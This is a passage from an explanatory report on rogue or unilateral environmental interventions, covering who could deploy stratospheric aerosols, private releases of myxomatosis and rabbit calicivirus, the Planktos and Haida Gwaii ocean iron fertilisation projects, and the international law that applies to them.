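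Early detection helps only if someone can then make the deployer stop. For a private company, that power lies mainly with its home state, along with the countries that host its bases. A lone deployer may not want secrecy, since a company that sells its releases, as Make Sunsets does, has good reason to advertise them.

Much of the evidence on aircraft and detection comes from Wake Smith, who co-wrote the 2018 cost study, the 2025 analysis of who could deploy and the 2026 study of detection, so the three papers don't independently confirm each other. Smith knows the industry well. He was formerly chief executive of an aircraft-modification company and chief operating officer of the cargo airline Atlas Air, according to Physics World's *Could an anti-global warming atmospheric spraying program really work?*

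### Smaller, slower and cruder schemes

The list of ten states applies only to cooling the planet by 1°C by 2050, a scenario that Horton and colleagues call extreme and do not think sensible, since the cooling would be more than twice as fast as the present warming. They exclude schemes that build up over several decades or cover only one region. More actors could achieve a less demanding goal. In 2018 Smith and Wagner wrote that dozens of countries had the money and expertise for their slower programme, and noted that about 50 had military budgets above $3 billion. That was a looser test, because a country can have a large budget but no engine industry.

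A slow start is also easier for a private actor. David Keith, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, said at a conference that a modest deployment could begin in a couple of years, SRM360 reported. But a modest start would achieve little. Eight tankers would cool the world by about 0.02°C, which nobody would notice.

Flying nearer the poles would avoid the need for a new aircraft, because the tropopause is low enough there for existing planes to reach. Schiff's *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Update* summarises results in which 12 million tonnes of sulphates a year, released there in spring and autumn, cool the world by 0.6°C. At moderate latitudes, about 20 million tonnes would cool it by 2°C, so each tonne released near the poles has roughly half the cooling effect. Operators would fit tanks, pumps and nozzles to ordinary aircraft and remove them after the season.

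The polar route is the strongest objection to the view that only a few states could act, because it does not depend on new engines. Lifting 12 million tonnes would still take about 330 planes, if each carried 100 tonnes and flew twice a day for half the year. A rich individual who could lease cargo planes could operate a tenth of that fleet, which would cool the world by about 0.06°C.

Airports are also a problem. In a polar scheme that Smith described to an audience at Harvard, Stockholm, St Petersburg and Anchorage airports would have to double in size, and Chile and Argentina would each need a new one. Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024) reports his estimate of about $15 billion for this and his conclusion that only the largest economies could pay. The richest individuals could also pay $15 billion, but they would find it harder to get the agreement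 of Sweden, Russia, the United States, Chile and Argentina.

A deployer who did not care about side effects could do without bases in both hemispheres. Cooling only part of the planet could strengthen North Atlantic hurricanes, kill off parts of the Amazon rainforest and cause drought in parts of Africa, according to a Royal Society review described in Briefly's *Solar geoengineering in wrong hands could wreak climate havoc, scientists warn*. So the need for runways on several continents restrains a careful deployer more than a reckless one, though the reckless one would still have to lift enough sulphur to affect the climate.

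Reynolds and Wagner, in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, imagine many private groups or individuals each launching small high-altitude balloons. No engine maker or airport could stop them, and a government would have no single fleet to ground. But if each balloon carried a kilogram of sulphur dioxide, delivering a million tonnes a year would take a billion balloons and, at $40,000 a tonne, cost $40 billion.

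### With a government's protection

Most of these obstacles shrink if a powerful state wants the project to succeed. Horton and colleagues say that aerospace firms would need at least tacit support from their governments, which a government can give by not intervening. An American company could then buy engines and perhaps use American bases abroad. China might object, but Horton and colleagues think no one can know in advance whether either superpower could stop the other, and they warn that a dispute could add to the risk of war.

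The United States once went ahead with a similar project despite objections. Under a US Air Force contract in the early 1960s, a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned to put a belt of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. Astronomers protested, and the Soviet Union threatened to destroy the belt by launching needles in the opposite direction. The Americans judged the threat empty and released the needles in May 1963. The laboratory did the work, but its government's power made the objections ineffective.

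A private deployer could also benefit if the superpowers did not care much about its scheme. Horton and colleagues assume that both would have strong views on rapid, planet-wide cooling. They say that other states would have more freedom if the superpowers did not. That assumption is less likely to hold for a scheme that cools the world by a few hundredths of a degree. A company might find a small country willing to host it and grow before the United States or China decided to act. But to grow, it would need more aircraft, and it would again have to buy them from suppliers that the larger powers can influence.

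These constraints are consistent with *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), an article from Harvard's Salata Institute, which reports that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

### What climate researchers expect

Many climate researchers seem more worried. *Climate scientists expect attempts to dim the sun by 2100* (Dinneen and Cuff, 2025) reported on a *New Scientist* poll of researchers who had contributed to the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science. Two thirds expected countries or private groups to attempt large-scale solar geoengineering this century, 9% did not, and a quarter didn't know. More than half thought a "rogue actor" would be behind it, according to a column on Magzter.

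The poll contradicts the engineering studies less than it seems to, because its term "rogue actor" covered a private company, a billionaire or a state acting alone. The United States would be a rogue actor under the poll's definition if it cooled the planet without asking anyone, which Horton and colleagues consider possible. The published totals do not show how many respondents had a billionaire in mind.

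The magazine invited nearly 800 researchers to take the poll and 120 replied, according to SRM360's *Experts weigh in on SRM*, and those who were already worried may have been more likely to answer. The respondents know the climate well, but the answer depends at least as much on engine sales and power politics, where most of them have no special expertise. The poll also asked about attempts, so a researcher who expected a billionaire to send up a few planes and a government to ground them within a month could have answered yes.

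## What happened when private individuals released organisms that spread?

Private individuals have changed the wildlife of whole countries by releasing a few animals or a small dose of virus. The organisms multiplied on their own, so these people needed none of the aircraft and engines that someone would have to buy to cool the planet. In France in 1952, a physician infected two rabbits with a virus that then killed most of the wild rabbits in France and Britain. In New Zealand in 1997, farmers spread a different rabbit virus that their government had just refused to let in.

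An earlier private release led to the use of viruses against rabbits. In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin released 12 pairs of wild rabbits at Barwon Park, his property in the Australian colony of Victoria (Ashworth 2022). He wanted to hunt them as he had in England, and within a decade there were millions, according to *Rooting Out Invasive Species*. Other settlers also released rabbits. PestSmart's *Key facts about rabbit biocontrol in Australia* lists two founding releases in South Australia alongside Austin's, all between 1857 and 1860. But geneticists concluded in 2022 that the invasion came mainly from Austin's rabbits. Nobody knows how large the population became. PestSmart puts it at 600 million in the late 1940s, while Ashworth cites an estimate of 3 billion by 1950.

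In 1950 Australian government scientists released the myxoma virus against these rabbits. The virus causes myxomatosis, which is mild in some wild American rabbits, but at first it killed 99.8% of the European rabbits it infected, according to PestSmart.

### Two infected rabbits in France

Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, a retired professor of medicine who had specialised in children's infectious diseases, read about the Australian success. Rabbits were damaging the crops on his enclosed estate of about three square kilometres at Maillebois, west of Paris. He believed that the enclosure would contain the virus.

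In June 1952 Paul-Félix Armand-Delille inoculated two wild rabbits on his estate in France with a Brazilian strain of myxoma virus from a collection in Lausanne, according to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*. Within six weeks 98% of the rabbits on the estate were dead. Within four months an infected carcass was found 50 kilometres away.

Two vets at the Pasteur Institute identified myxomatosis in French rabbits before they knew where it had come from. *Le myxome infectieux du lapin dans les garennes françaises* (Jacotot and Vallée, 1953) reports that they heard in early October that rabbits were dying in large numbers around Rambouillet, and that a landowner sent them a carcass. Every domestic rabbit they inoculated died. When they housed healthy rabbits with sick ones, the disease spread in 14 of 17 trials, once after 24 hours of contact. It usually killed in less than ten days, and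 mosquitoes could also carry it. One of their hypotheses was that a careless landowner had used it as a biological weapon against his own rabbits.

By January 1953 the virus was in at least three French departments. Jacotot and Vallée already thought it impossible to stop among wild rabbits and advised vets to focus on protecting domestic ones. By October it had reached more than thirty departments, as Fourchy (1953) reported in the forestry article *Myxomatose, lapin de garenne et reboisement*. An estimated 45% of France's wild rabbits and 35% of its domestic ones died within a year of the release.

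The virus also spread to Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Spain, Britain and Ireland. European countries tried hard to control it but failed. It reached Britain in 1953 and within a year had killed tens of millions of rabbits from Kent to the Shetlands, according to a summary of Bartrip (2008), in *Myxomatosis*. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* cites an estimate that Britain's wild rabbit population fell by 99%.

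Armand-Delille may not have been the only person responsible for the British outbreak. Time's *Better Without Flopsy* called the virus's arrival accidental, but *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* describes it as clearly deliberate, and Bartrip names someone who may have brought it from France on purpose. If he is right, a second private individual separately decided to release the virus in another country. Armand-Delille's release had made this much easier, because every sick rabbit in northern France was now a source of the virus.

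### A fine and a gold medal

Foresters gained a great deal from the rabbits' disappearance. According to Fourchy, the committee for France's replanting programme had dropped some provinces from its priority list solely because they had too many rabbits. Elsewhere, protecting young trees from rabbits often doubled the cost of planting them. He urged forest owners to replant while the rabbits were gone. He suspected that rabbits had cost the country more than their disappearance would, but he was writing for foresters and gave no national figures.

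Hunters and rabbit breeders bore much of the loss. On one set of French hunts, the number of rabbits killed fell by about 98% between the 1952–53 and 1956–57 seasons. Breeders lost rabbits kept for meat and fur, although by October 1953 Fourchy was recommending a cheap and effective vaccine. In Britain, people found dying rabbits with swollen heads on the roads, and outraged readers sent many letters to *The Times* of London. In Spain, myxomatosis and a later rabbit disease together deprived the Iberian lynx of much of its food, according to *Exploring Host–Pathogen Interactions through Biological Control*.

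Some of the harm came decades later, to a different species. In January 1953 Jacotot and Vallée stated that hares did not catch myxomatosis. That July a French farmer clapped to scare off a hare, and it came towards him because it was blind. It had the same lesions as the infected rabbits nearby, according to Magallon, Bazin and Bazin (1953), in *Myxomatose du Lièvre*. Such cases remained rare until 2018, when a form of the virus adapted to hares emerged in Spain and markedly reduced the number of Iberian hares. *Outbreak of an Emerging Recombinant of Myxoma Virus ha‐MYXV* describes its later appearance in Austria. Even a careful assessment in 1952 could not have tested this form of the virus, because it did not exist yet.

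A court convicted Armand-Delille in January 1955, two and a half years after the release, and fined him 5,000 francs. Fourchy had quoted an estimate that a hectare of forest could earn its owner 10,000 francs a year and that rabbits destroyed half of this. By that estimate, the fine equaled one year's rabbit damage on one of the estate's roughly 300 hectares. A landowner who expected such a penalty would still have had good reason to release the virus.

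In June 1956 Bernard Dufay, the honorary head of the French forestry service, awarded Armand-Delille a gold medal with the doctor on one side and a dead rabbit on the other. Farmers and foresters praised him, while rabbit hunters condemned him. British farmers also benefited from having fewer rabbits, so opinion did not simply follow national lines. But nobody in the affected states had any say beforehand, whether they stood to gain or lose.

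The benefit faded as rabbits evolved resistance. *Myxomatose* (2019) reports that they did so separately in France, Britain and Australia, through the same genetic mechanisms. Natural England's *Rabbits*, an undated advice note, puts the British population at 35% to 40% of its pre-disease level, growing by about 2% a year. At that rate, it would take roughly another 50 years to recover fully.

### The virus New Zealand refused

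Rabbit haemorrhagic disease, also called rabbit calicivirus disease, first appeared in China in 1984 and killed 140 million domestic rabbits there in under a year, according to *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease (RHD) and rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (RHDV)*. New Zealand farmers wanted the virus because they were losing money to rabbits and had lost government funding to control them. According to an official inquiry, the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment's *The Rabbit Calicivirus Disease (RCD) Saga* (1998), the state paid 50% to 85% of the national cost of rabbit control until 1979, withdrew that money over the next decade, and ended its last grants, for the worst-affected areas, in 1995. In the 1991–92 season, 72% of farms in severely infested areas spent more cash than they earned, and 28% were no longer financially viable.

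The government also gave farmers reason to expect a virus. It refused two applications to import myxoma, but with the second refusal, in 1993, it promised $1 million for research on the newer disease. In October 1995 the virus that causes it escaped from an Australian quarantine station on Wardang Island and killed large numbers of rabbits on the mainland. In mid-1996 a group that included ten regional councils asked the New Zealand government for permission to release the virus, according to Te Ara, the country's official online encyclopedia.

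The deputy head of the agriculture ministry refused the application on 2 July 1997. His reasons were that scientists understood too little about how the disease spread, that it might not control rabbits well, and that the applicants had no adequate plan for managing it. He did not think the dangers to people and other species justified a refusal on their own.

In late August, dead rabbits from the Cromwell area of Central Otago tested positive for the virus. Someone had smuggled it in, probably from Australia. Farmers then spread it by mincing the organs of dead rabbits in kitchen blenders, diluting the mixture and pouring it over bait. The disease moved through the district, into the neighbouring Mackenzie Country and later throughout New Zealand.

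The Commissioner thought the refusal looked unfair to farmers. Officials had approved other organisms for pest control, such as a beetle that eats heather, while admitting that nobody could predict how well they would work. But he pointed out that the reasons for the refusal made no difference if the smugglers had decided to act before they heard it. They may well have done, since rumours of the virus had circulated for weeks before the ministry confirmed it.

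A better consultation might not have stopped the farmers either. The ministry had already consulted more widely than the law required, according to Fitzgerald and Wilkinson. Money and years of official encouragement explain the farmers' behaviour better than any flaw in the procedure.

As with the Swarm satellites, the import went ahead after a refusal, but nobody has shown that the New Zealand applicants smuggled the virus in. The Commissioner's inquiry attributed the import to a "person or persons unknown".

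### Accepting an illegal release

When the virus was confirmed, ministry staff went to four farms near Cromwell, but they were already saying in private that they could not eradicate it, according to the Otago Daily Times' *1997*. The authorities also put up roadblocks, New Zealand Geographic's *A virus to cure a plague* reports. These efforts had little chance of success. Australia had prepared a plan for containing an escape from Wardang Island, but the virus still got away, as Effler (2015) notes in a review of the book *Australia's War against Rabbits*. New Zealand also needed help from people who wanted the virus to spread, and a farmer could start an outbreak on the far side of a roadblock with one dead rabbit and a blender.

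The government soon gave up and legalized the virus. The New Zealand Parliament's *Biosecurity (Rabbit Calicivirus) Amendment Act 1998*, which received assent in March of that year, declared that the virus had been established in the country since 24 September 1997, about a month after its discovery. Farmers and local land-care groups could then buy and release the virus, according to Peden's *Rabbits killed by RHD*.

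This was sensible once containment had failed, because a ban would not have removed the virus and would have stopped only law-abiding farmers from using it. But if farmers expect the government to legalise a virus as soon as it has spread widely, they have less reason to respect a refusal, since they could get it reversed by starting the outbreak themselves.

A government can reduce this incentive by legalising the organism but still punishing whoever brought it in. To do that, it has to find them, and a community that benefits from an illegal release has little reason to give evidence. Almost 11 years after the discovery, three farmers at Tarras in Central Otago asked a *New Zealand Geographic* journalist how they could be sure that talking to her would not lead to prosecution. A ministry detective had warned her that people there would be hard to interview.

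Years later, officials preparing to release a stronger strain lawfully worried about a repeat. Canterbury's regional council warned farmers that an illegal or unmanaged release would reduce the strain's benefits, according to Rural News Group. But the outlet also quoted the view that farmers were under less pressure than in 1997 and would not do it again.

### What happened to the rabbits

The virus killed many rabbits at first. Hunters at the annual Easter rabbit-shooting contest in Alexandra, Central Otago, killed nearly 24,000 rabbits in 1997, before the virus arrived, and 5,290 in 1998, according to Animal People's *Easter bunny blasters want more targets* (1998). This 78% fall is only a rough guide to the virus's effect, because the number killed also depends on how many people shoot and for how long.

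For about two decades after its release, the virus was the main check on New Zealand's rabbits, but by the end of that time it was losing its effect in some places and landowners were returning to poison and other methods, according to *Refining Operational Practice for Controlling Introduced European Rabbits on Agricultural Lands*. The ministry's doubts about its effectiveness were therefore mostly wrong in the short run but partly right in the long run. Pet and farmed rabbits continued to die of the disease, the New Zealand Herald reported, and a farmers' leader in Northland told owners to vaccinate them.

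The people in the New Zealand case defied a refusal, but there is no clear evidence that their release harmed another country. Australia, the nearest large neighbour with wild rabbits, already had the virus, and the smugglers probably got it there. *Domestic European Rabbits Oryctolagus cuniculus* reports that a newer variant, which appeared years later, reached Australia and New Zealand independently.

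The newer variant also suggests that the smugglers may only have hastened the virus's arrival in New Zealand. When first detected in Australia, the variant closely resembled a Portuguese virus, and it may have arrived on an air passenger's clothes or shoes. The original virus was already spreading in Australia, so it might eventually have reached New Zealand by accident. The smugglers still deprived the government of whatever time it had left to prepare a managed release.

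### When a release fails

Many organisms that people release never become established. New Zealand has introduced at least 321 species since 1874 to control pests and weeds or break down animal dung, but the Commissioner counted only 75 that became established. Before Armand-Delille, others had tried to introduce the myxoma virus to Europe without lasting success. Anyone who judges only from the famous invasions will overestimate how often a single release succeeds.

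Repeated attempts make it more likely that at least one release will succeed. If each attempt had the 23% chance of success that the New Zealand figures imply, ten independent attempts would have a 93% chance of at least one success. A failed release usually has few consequences for the person responsible, and that person or someone else can try again, but a successful release may be permanent. Faune sauvage (2007), a French wildlife journal, reported that myxomatosis was still keeping rabbit populations down 55 years after Armand-Delille infected his two rabbits.

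## What happened when companies fertilised the ocean with iron?

Private ventures put iron into the sea at least three times between 1998 and 2012. The largest release, off Haida Gwaii in 2012, was followed by a plankton bloom visible in satellite images, but nobody has shown that it stored carbon for long or brought back salmon. A company abandoned a similar plan near the Galápagos in 2008 because it ran out of money. Governments responded with several resolutions and, in 2013, a treaty amendment that is still not in force.

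### What iron does in seawater

In the Southern Ocean and parts of the Pacific, the surface water has plenty of nitrate and phosphate but few plankton, because it has too little iron. Adding iron makes microscopic plants multiply and take up carbon dioxide. Animals and bacteria near the surface consume most of this growth and release the carbon again. The rest sinks as dead cells and droppings. Carbon that reaches deep water can stay there for decades or centuries before currents bring it back up.

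The oceanographer John Martin made the idea famous in 1988 with a joke: "Give me half a tanker of iron, and I'll give you an ice age." *Ocean Fertilization* (Strong, Cullen and Chisholm, 2009) reviewed the dozen scientific experiments that followed. Iron usually made plankton grow in iron-poor water, but the amount of carbon that sank varied greatly. In a 2002 experiment in the Gulf of Alaska, only 8% of the carbon that the plankton took up sank below 120 metres. In a 2004 experiment in the Southern Ocean, most of the carbon was not consumed near the surface. In 2009 small crustaceans ate much of another Southern Ocean bloom, and almost no carbon sank.

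In computer models, even an enormous programme does little for the climate. In one, fertilising the whole Southern Ocean for a century offset about 20% of human emissions, an upper limit that nobody could reach in practice. The same simulation produced a huge area without oxygen in the south-western Indian Ocean. Plankton that use up nutrients in one place leave less for plankton elsewhere, so fisheries far from the release could suffer. Such harm might be hard to distinguish from the ocean's natural variation until it was irreversible.

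Strong and colleagues concluded that people should give up on iron fertilisation as a climate measure but keep it as a research tool. Other oceanographers wanted larger experiments to find out how much carbon fertilisation could store and what harm it would do.

### Planktos and the Galápagos plan

Companies became interested well before any experiment had measured how much carbon sank. In 1998 Ocean Farming, founded by the American engineer Michael Markels, fertilised two patches of about nine square kilometres in the Gulf of Mexico to raise more fish. The bloom grew less than he had hoped, probably because the water also lacked phosphorus. The company reportedly leased 800,000 square miles of ocean from the Marshall Islands for the same purpose, but never fertilised it. Markels then turned to carbon credits, which polluters buy to offset their emissions. In 2001 he and a colleague quoted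 a price of $2 per ton of carbon dioxide, including profit.

Russ George, later the chief scientist of the Haida Gwaii project, began working on ocean fertilisation in 2002. His Planktos Foundation scattered iron-bearing paint pigment east of Hawaii from a yacht belonging to the musician Neil Young. George claimed to have offset the carbon footprint of his home town but never published the results. By 2005 the foundation had become a company. In late 2006 Planktos reportedly gave carbon credits to two Californian environmental groups based on a fertilisation it had not yet carried out.

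That fertilisation was to cover 10,000 square kilometres near the Galápagos Islands. Planktos planned to use 100 tons of iron particles, according to ETC Group's *Planktos's commercial ocean iron fertilization carbon-trading gambit* (2007). This was roughly 10 kilograms per square kilometre, not much more than the 6 kilograms scientists had used in the Gulf of Alaska, but the area was over 40 times larger than in any earlier experiment.

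ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, asked the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to stop the project. The World Wildlife Fund called it too large and dangerous a step, and Ecuador's government, which owns the Galápagos, expressed alarm. The EPA said it would not permit the release from a ship flying the American flag. Planktos replied that its ship, the *Weatherbird II*, would not fly that flag, although it was registered in the United States. A company could try to avoid its home regulator by acting under another country's jurisdiction, as with Swarm's launch from India.

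The ship left the American east coast in late 2007 for an undisclosed part of the Atlantic. When it approached the Canary Islands, reportedly for supplies, Spain refused to let it into port, so it went to Madeira. The campaign group Sea Shepherd says it had already confronted the ship in Bermuda. In February 2008 Planktos postponed the project indefinitely because it could not raise the money, and blamed a "disinformation campaign" by opponents of carbon offsets. *Planktos dead in the water* (Courtland, 2008) noted that the states party to the dumping treaties had by then called large-scale fertilisation unjustified, but that their statement had no legal power to stop the company.

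Planktos was easy to stop because it needed investors who cared about publicity and ports that would admit its ship. George's next project had an already committed sponsor and its own harbour.

### Who decided in Old Massett?

Old Massett, a village of the Haida, the indigenous people of Haida Gwaii, sponsored the project. Its members voted to spend $2.5 million financing the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation, according to Haida Gwaii Observer's *Divided worldviews at play in debate over ocean fertilization*. George said the council had approached him because the village's salmon were declining. John Disney, the council's economic development director, said villagers had approved the project and the council's lawyers had cleared it, as Fountain (2012) reported in *A Rogue Climate Experiment Outrages Scientists*.

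The village's vote did not settle the matter for other Haida on the same islands. The Council of the Haida Nation quickly distanced itself from the project, according to The Northern View's *More consultation needed on ocean fertilization experiment*. Hereditary and elected Haida leaders said that such projects posed "unacceptable risks to the marine environment".

A spokesman for Canada's environment minister said that officials had twice warned the company that the plan would breach international agreements, in addition to the warning about Canadian law. Disney replied that at least seven government agencies had known about the project. The American ocean agency NOAA had lent the company 20 drifting buoys to measure the water, but said afterwards that the company had "misled" it by not mentioning the iron.

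The crew released 90 tons of iron sulphate in July, 10 tons of iron oxide in August, and another 10 tons of each some days later, according to CPR Survey's *More animal plankton after iron fertilisation?* (2014). That adds up to 120 tons. Scientific American's *Can Controversial Ocean Iron Fertilization Save Salmon?* gives a total of about 110 metric tons, or roughly 120 US short tons. Either total is roughly ten times as much as in any earlier experiment.

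### How large was the bloom?

The published figures for the bloom are 10,000 and 35,000 square kilometres. The smaller is the area the company expected and hoped to restore, according to a company document from September 2012 quoted in *A Brief Primer on Ocean Fertilization in the CBD* (Currie, 2012). The larger appeared a year later in a newspaper feature, reposted as *Haida Gwai Iron Experiment* (2013), which described the bloom as "visible from space".

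The two figures probably describe different things. The first seems to have begun as a target, and the second is the area of the bloom visible in satellite images after the iron and plankton had spread. That area also depends on the date of the image and on how green the water must be to count as bloom. Neither figure is a precise measurement.

It is much better established that a bloom occurred. Deep Sea News' *Satellite imagery of the illegal Canadian iron dumping experiment* (2012) describes how a NASA scientist compared satellite data from before and after the dumping, because a single picture could not distinguish a bloom from natural swirls. Batten and Gower (2014) report in *Did the iron fertilization near Haida Gwaii in 2012 affect the pelagic...* that the bloom was strongly visible in late August and detectable through September.

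### Did it help the salmon or the climate?

Batten and Gower compared plankton samples from 2000–2011 with samples that commercial ships had collected in the same region, near the fertilised patch. The survey that runs this sampling reported more copepods than average in 2012. Copepods are small crustaceans that many fish eat, so this fits the company's theory that iron would feed salmon.

In autumn 2013 pink salmon returned to Alaska and northern British Columbia in record numbers, and George credited the iron. Pink salmon spend a little over a year at sea, so the fish that returned in 2013 had entered the ocean in 2012, which fitted his claim. But his successor said the company had no evidence of a direct link. Kearney (2015) accepted that the iron had produced an unusually strong bloom, but noted that nobody had measured a direct response higher up the food web. The same was true of an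 earlier bloom fed by volcanic iron.

The site made it especially hard to show what effect the added iron had. The company chose a Haida eddy, a large rotating body of water that carries iron from the coast out to sea and can produce blooms naturally. Scientists told McKnight (2012), in *Iron-fertilizing experiment took place in worst possible spot, say scientists*, that the effect of the added iron was impossible to determine without proper isolation. To separate it from the effect of the natural iron, the company would have needed a similar eddy without added iron for comparison, and preferably several of each. Comparing 2012 with earlier years shows that the year was unusual but doesn't explain why. Any effect on salmon is even harder to establish, because salmon feed over a vast area and their numbers vary greatly from year to year.

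There is even less evidence about carbon. Mark Wells, a marine scientist at the University of Maine, thought it "extraordinarily unlikely" that George could prove any permanent removal. The company later listed a draft conference paper and a satellite study on its website but no peer-reviewed papers. Even Victor Smetacek, one of the oceanographers who had called for larger experiments, described the project as "disastrous" for legitimate research.

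Earlier experiments allow a rough estimate of how much carbon dioxide the project could have stored. The load contained about 34 tonnes of iron if the sulphate was the common hydrated kind. In the Southern Ocean, each tonne of iron led plankton to take up about 3,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide on average. If 20% of the carbon then sank, as reviewers of those experiments assumed, the release would have stored about 23,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At the 8% measured in the Gulf of Alaska, it would have stored about 9,000 tonnes. In 2004, the world emitted 9,000 tonnes about every 10 seconds and 23,000 tonnes about every 25 seconds.

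Old Massett had hoped to recover its money by selling carbon credits. To earn back $2.5 million, it would have had to charge about $110 to $270 per tonne, compared with the $2 that Markels had promised. A company could repeat the work for less, but it would first have to convince buyers that the carbon had sunk.

### The village's case

People in Old Massett had reasons for backing the project besides profit. Kate Gannon and Mike Hulme's *Geoengineering at the "Edge of the World"* draws on Gannon's interviews with more than 40 people who had a strong interest in the project. She found a community that had long looked after its environment but had few jobs and a damaged fishery. The company offered a way to restore the salmon and earn an income that did not depend on logging, fishing or the Canadian government. That independence was a large part of the appeal for people who had fought hard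 for their autonomy.

George made a similar argument, calling the project the work of "a tiny village of people trying to take care of their backyard". He denied that it was geoengineering and said that 100 tons was negligible compared with the iron that enters the oceans naturally. Geoengineering Politics' *LC/LP Joins in Condemnation of Haida Experiment* (2012) quotes Joe Spears, a lawyer for the company and the village council, who called the dispute a clash between "big science and big NGOs" and "village science and indigenous peoples". Spears also pointed out that Charles Darwin had no PhD. Geoengineering Monitor's *B.C. village's ocean fertilization experiment probed* (2013) reproduces an interview in which Ken Rea of Old Massett complained that critics had called the project illegal and rogue without any evidence.

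George was right that the amount was too small to matter globally, but the company wanted to change a large patch of sea, so the local effect mattered. Spears had a fair point that a scientist does not need a title, but the main objection was that nobody outside the project could check its results. The company's directors came to share some of these doubts, and in 2013 they removed George, accusing him of falsely claiming a physics degree and of failing to share his methods for verifying how much carbon the bloom had captured.

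Gannon also asked 26 people to rank statements about ocean fertilisation by how much they agreed with them. Their answers fell into three groups. The first group thought fertilisation interfered with the natural order, the second wanted to test it, and the third thought people understood the ocean too poorly to try it yet. Better data might have changed the minds of the second and third groups, but probably not the first.

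### The search and the court case

Environment Canada, the environment ministry, opened an investigation. In March 2013 its officers obtained warrants to search the company's offices, those of a seafood firm, and the *Ocean Pearl*, the boat that had carried the iron. According to iNFOnews, the company asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to set the warrants aside or declare the alleged offences unenforceable. In early 2014 Justice Peter Voith dismissed the application, and the company faced up to ten charges.

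No charges followed, according to a later account in the Haida Gwaii Observer. No court decided whether the release had broken Canadian law. The company became inactive and did not fertilise the ocean again. Old Massett lost its investment, which may discourage imitators, but the investigation gave them little reason to expect punishment.

### What governments agreed

Governments began to respond in June 2007, when scientific advisers to the London Convention and its newer Protocol, the two treaties on dumping at sea, issued a "statement of concern" prompted by the Planktos plan. They warned that fertilising the ocean to store carbon could harm the environment and had little evidence behind it. That November the treaty parties endorsed the statement and agreed that the treaties covered ocean fertilisation, but left each state to consider proposals case by case, with "utmost caution".

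In May 2008 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), a treaty that almost every country except the United States has joined, asked governments to ensure that no ocean fertilisation took place until there was an adequate scientific basis for it and a global system to control it. They made an exception only for small scientific studies in coastal waters, and said these should not be used to sell carbon offsets. The exception was odd because the main iron-poor regions lie in the open ocean.

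In October 2008, the parties to the London treaties made a more practical exception, allowing legitimate scientific research anywhere. Under the assessment framework they adopted in 2010, a government should examine a project's likely effects before approving it and seek consent from the countries with jurisdiction or interests in the affected region. That year, the CBD parties extended their request to any climate-related geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, except small studies in a controlled setting.

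These decisions had some effect on public research. In January 2009 the German research ministry cited the CBD decision when it suspended an Indo-German experiment whose ship was already at sea. After independent reviews, the ministry let the scientists proceed, and they added 10 tonnes of iron sulphate. Three years later the Haida company released ten times as much without such a review. Soft law constrained scientists who depended on a ministry more than it constrained a company with its own money.

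After the Haida release, the parties to the London Convention and London Protocol unanimously adopted a statement of "grave concern". They acknowledged Canada's investigation but did not accuse Canada or the company of breaking the law.

In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol adopted an amendment to make the rule binding. It would require governments to prohibit listed kinds of marine geoengineering unless they had issued a permit. The list so far includes only ocean fertilisation, for which permits would be limited to legitimate research, but states could add other techniques later. The parties reaffirmed in the adopting resolution, London Protocol (2013), that the 2008 and 2010 resolutions would continue to apply until the amendment took effect.

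Two thirds of the Protocol's parties must accept the amendment. In January 2025 only six of 55 had ratified it, according to Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025), so 31 more were needed. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency that hosts the treaties, reported that the parties drew up a work plan to increase ratifications at their 2025 meeting. Even if they succeed, the amendment will not bind the United States, the home state of Planktos, unless the country joins the Protocol.

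### Did the 2012 release break international law?

Campaigners said that the release violated a United Nations moratorium and the London treaties. *Canada's ocean fertilization flap, and its significance*, a legal scholar's October 2012 post on Legal Planet, called this "simply not true". It argued that the CBD decisions behind the moratorium were purely advisory, and that the London resolutions did not legally oblige states to refrain from fertilisation research or to submit it for international assessment.

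The scholar was right about the CBD. Its parties had made a request to governments that was not legally binding, even though it was called a moratorium. The London treaties are a harder case because they are binding. They restrict dumping, but placing material in the sea for a purpose other than disposal does not count as dumping unless it is contrary to the treaties' aims. The Haida company wanted to feed plankton rather than dispose of iron, so it might seem to qualify for this exception.

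Duncan Currie, a lawyer writing for ETC Group, argued that the 2008 resolution had closed the loophole. In it, the parties had agreed that fertilisation other than legitimate research "should be considered as contrary to the aims" of the treaties. Canada's environment minister had called the project "non-scientific" and said that his ministry had not approved it. If the project was not legitimate research, then by Currie's argument the release counted as dumping and the binding rules applied.

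Currie's argument is stronger than the claim about a moratorium, because it uses the resolution to interpret a treaty that already binds its parties. But the argument depends on how much weight a court would give to a non-binding resolution worded with "should". The parties wrote a binding amendment a year later, which suggests that they did not think the existing rules were enough, though they may only have wanted to remove doubt.

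Even if Currie is right, Canada did not necessarily breach the treaties. They bind states, and a state does not automatically break them when a company ignores its warning. Canada's responsibility would depend on whether it met its duty of due diligence, which means taking reasonable measures to prevent the release. It had warned the company but did not stop the boat. The company was subject to Canadian law, under which prosecutors could have asked a court to decide whether the project was legitimate research.

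## How have governments responded to solar geoengineering start-ups?

Canada could apply an existing environmental statute to iron in the ocean, but governments have had fewer legal tools for dealing with companies that want to put particles in the stratosphere. Mexico has announced a prohibition, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has demanded information, and a few American states have passed bans. These measures have not stopped the field's two start-ups. Make Sunsets already releases sulphur dioxide, in amounts too small to affect the climate, and sells the releases to the public. Stardust hopes to sell planetary-scale cooling, but only to governments, and is still testing its particles in the laboratory.

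### Make Sunsets and its credits

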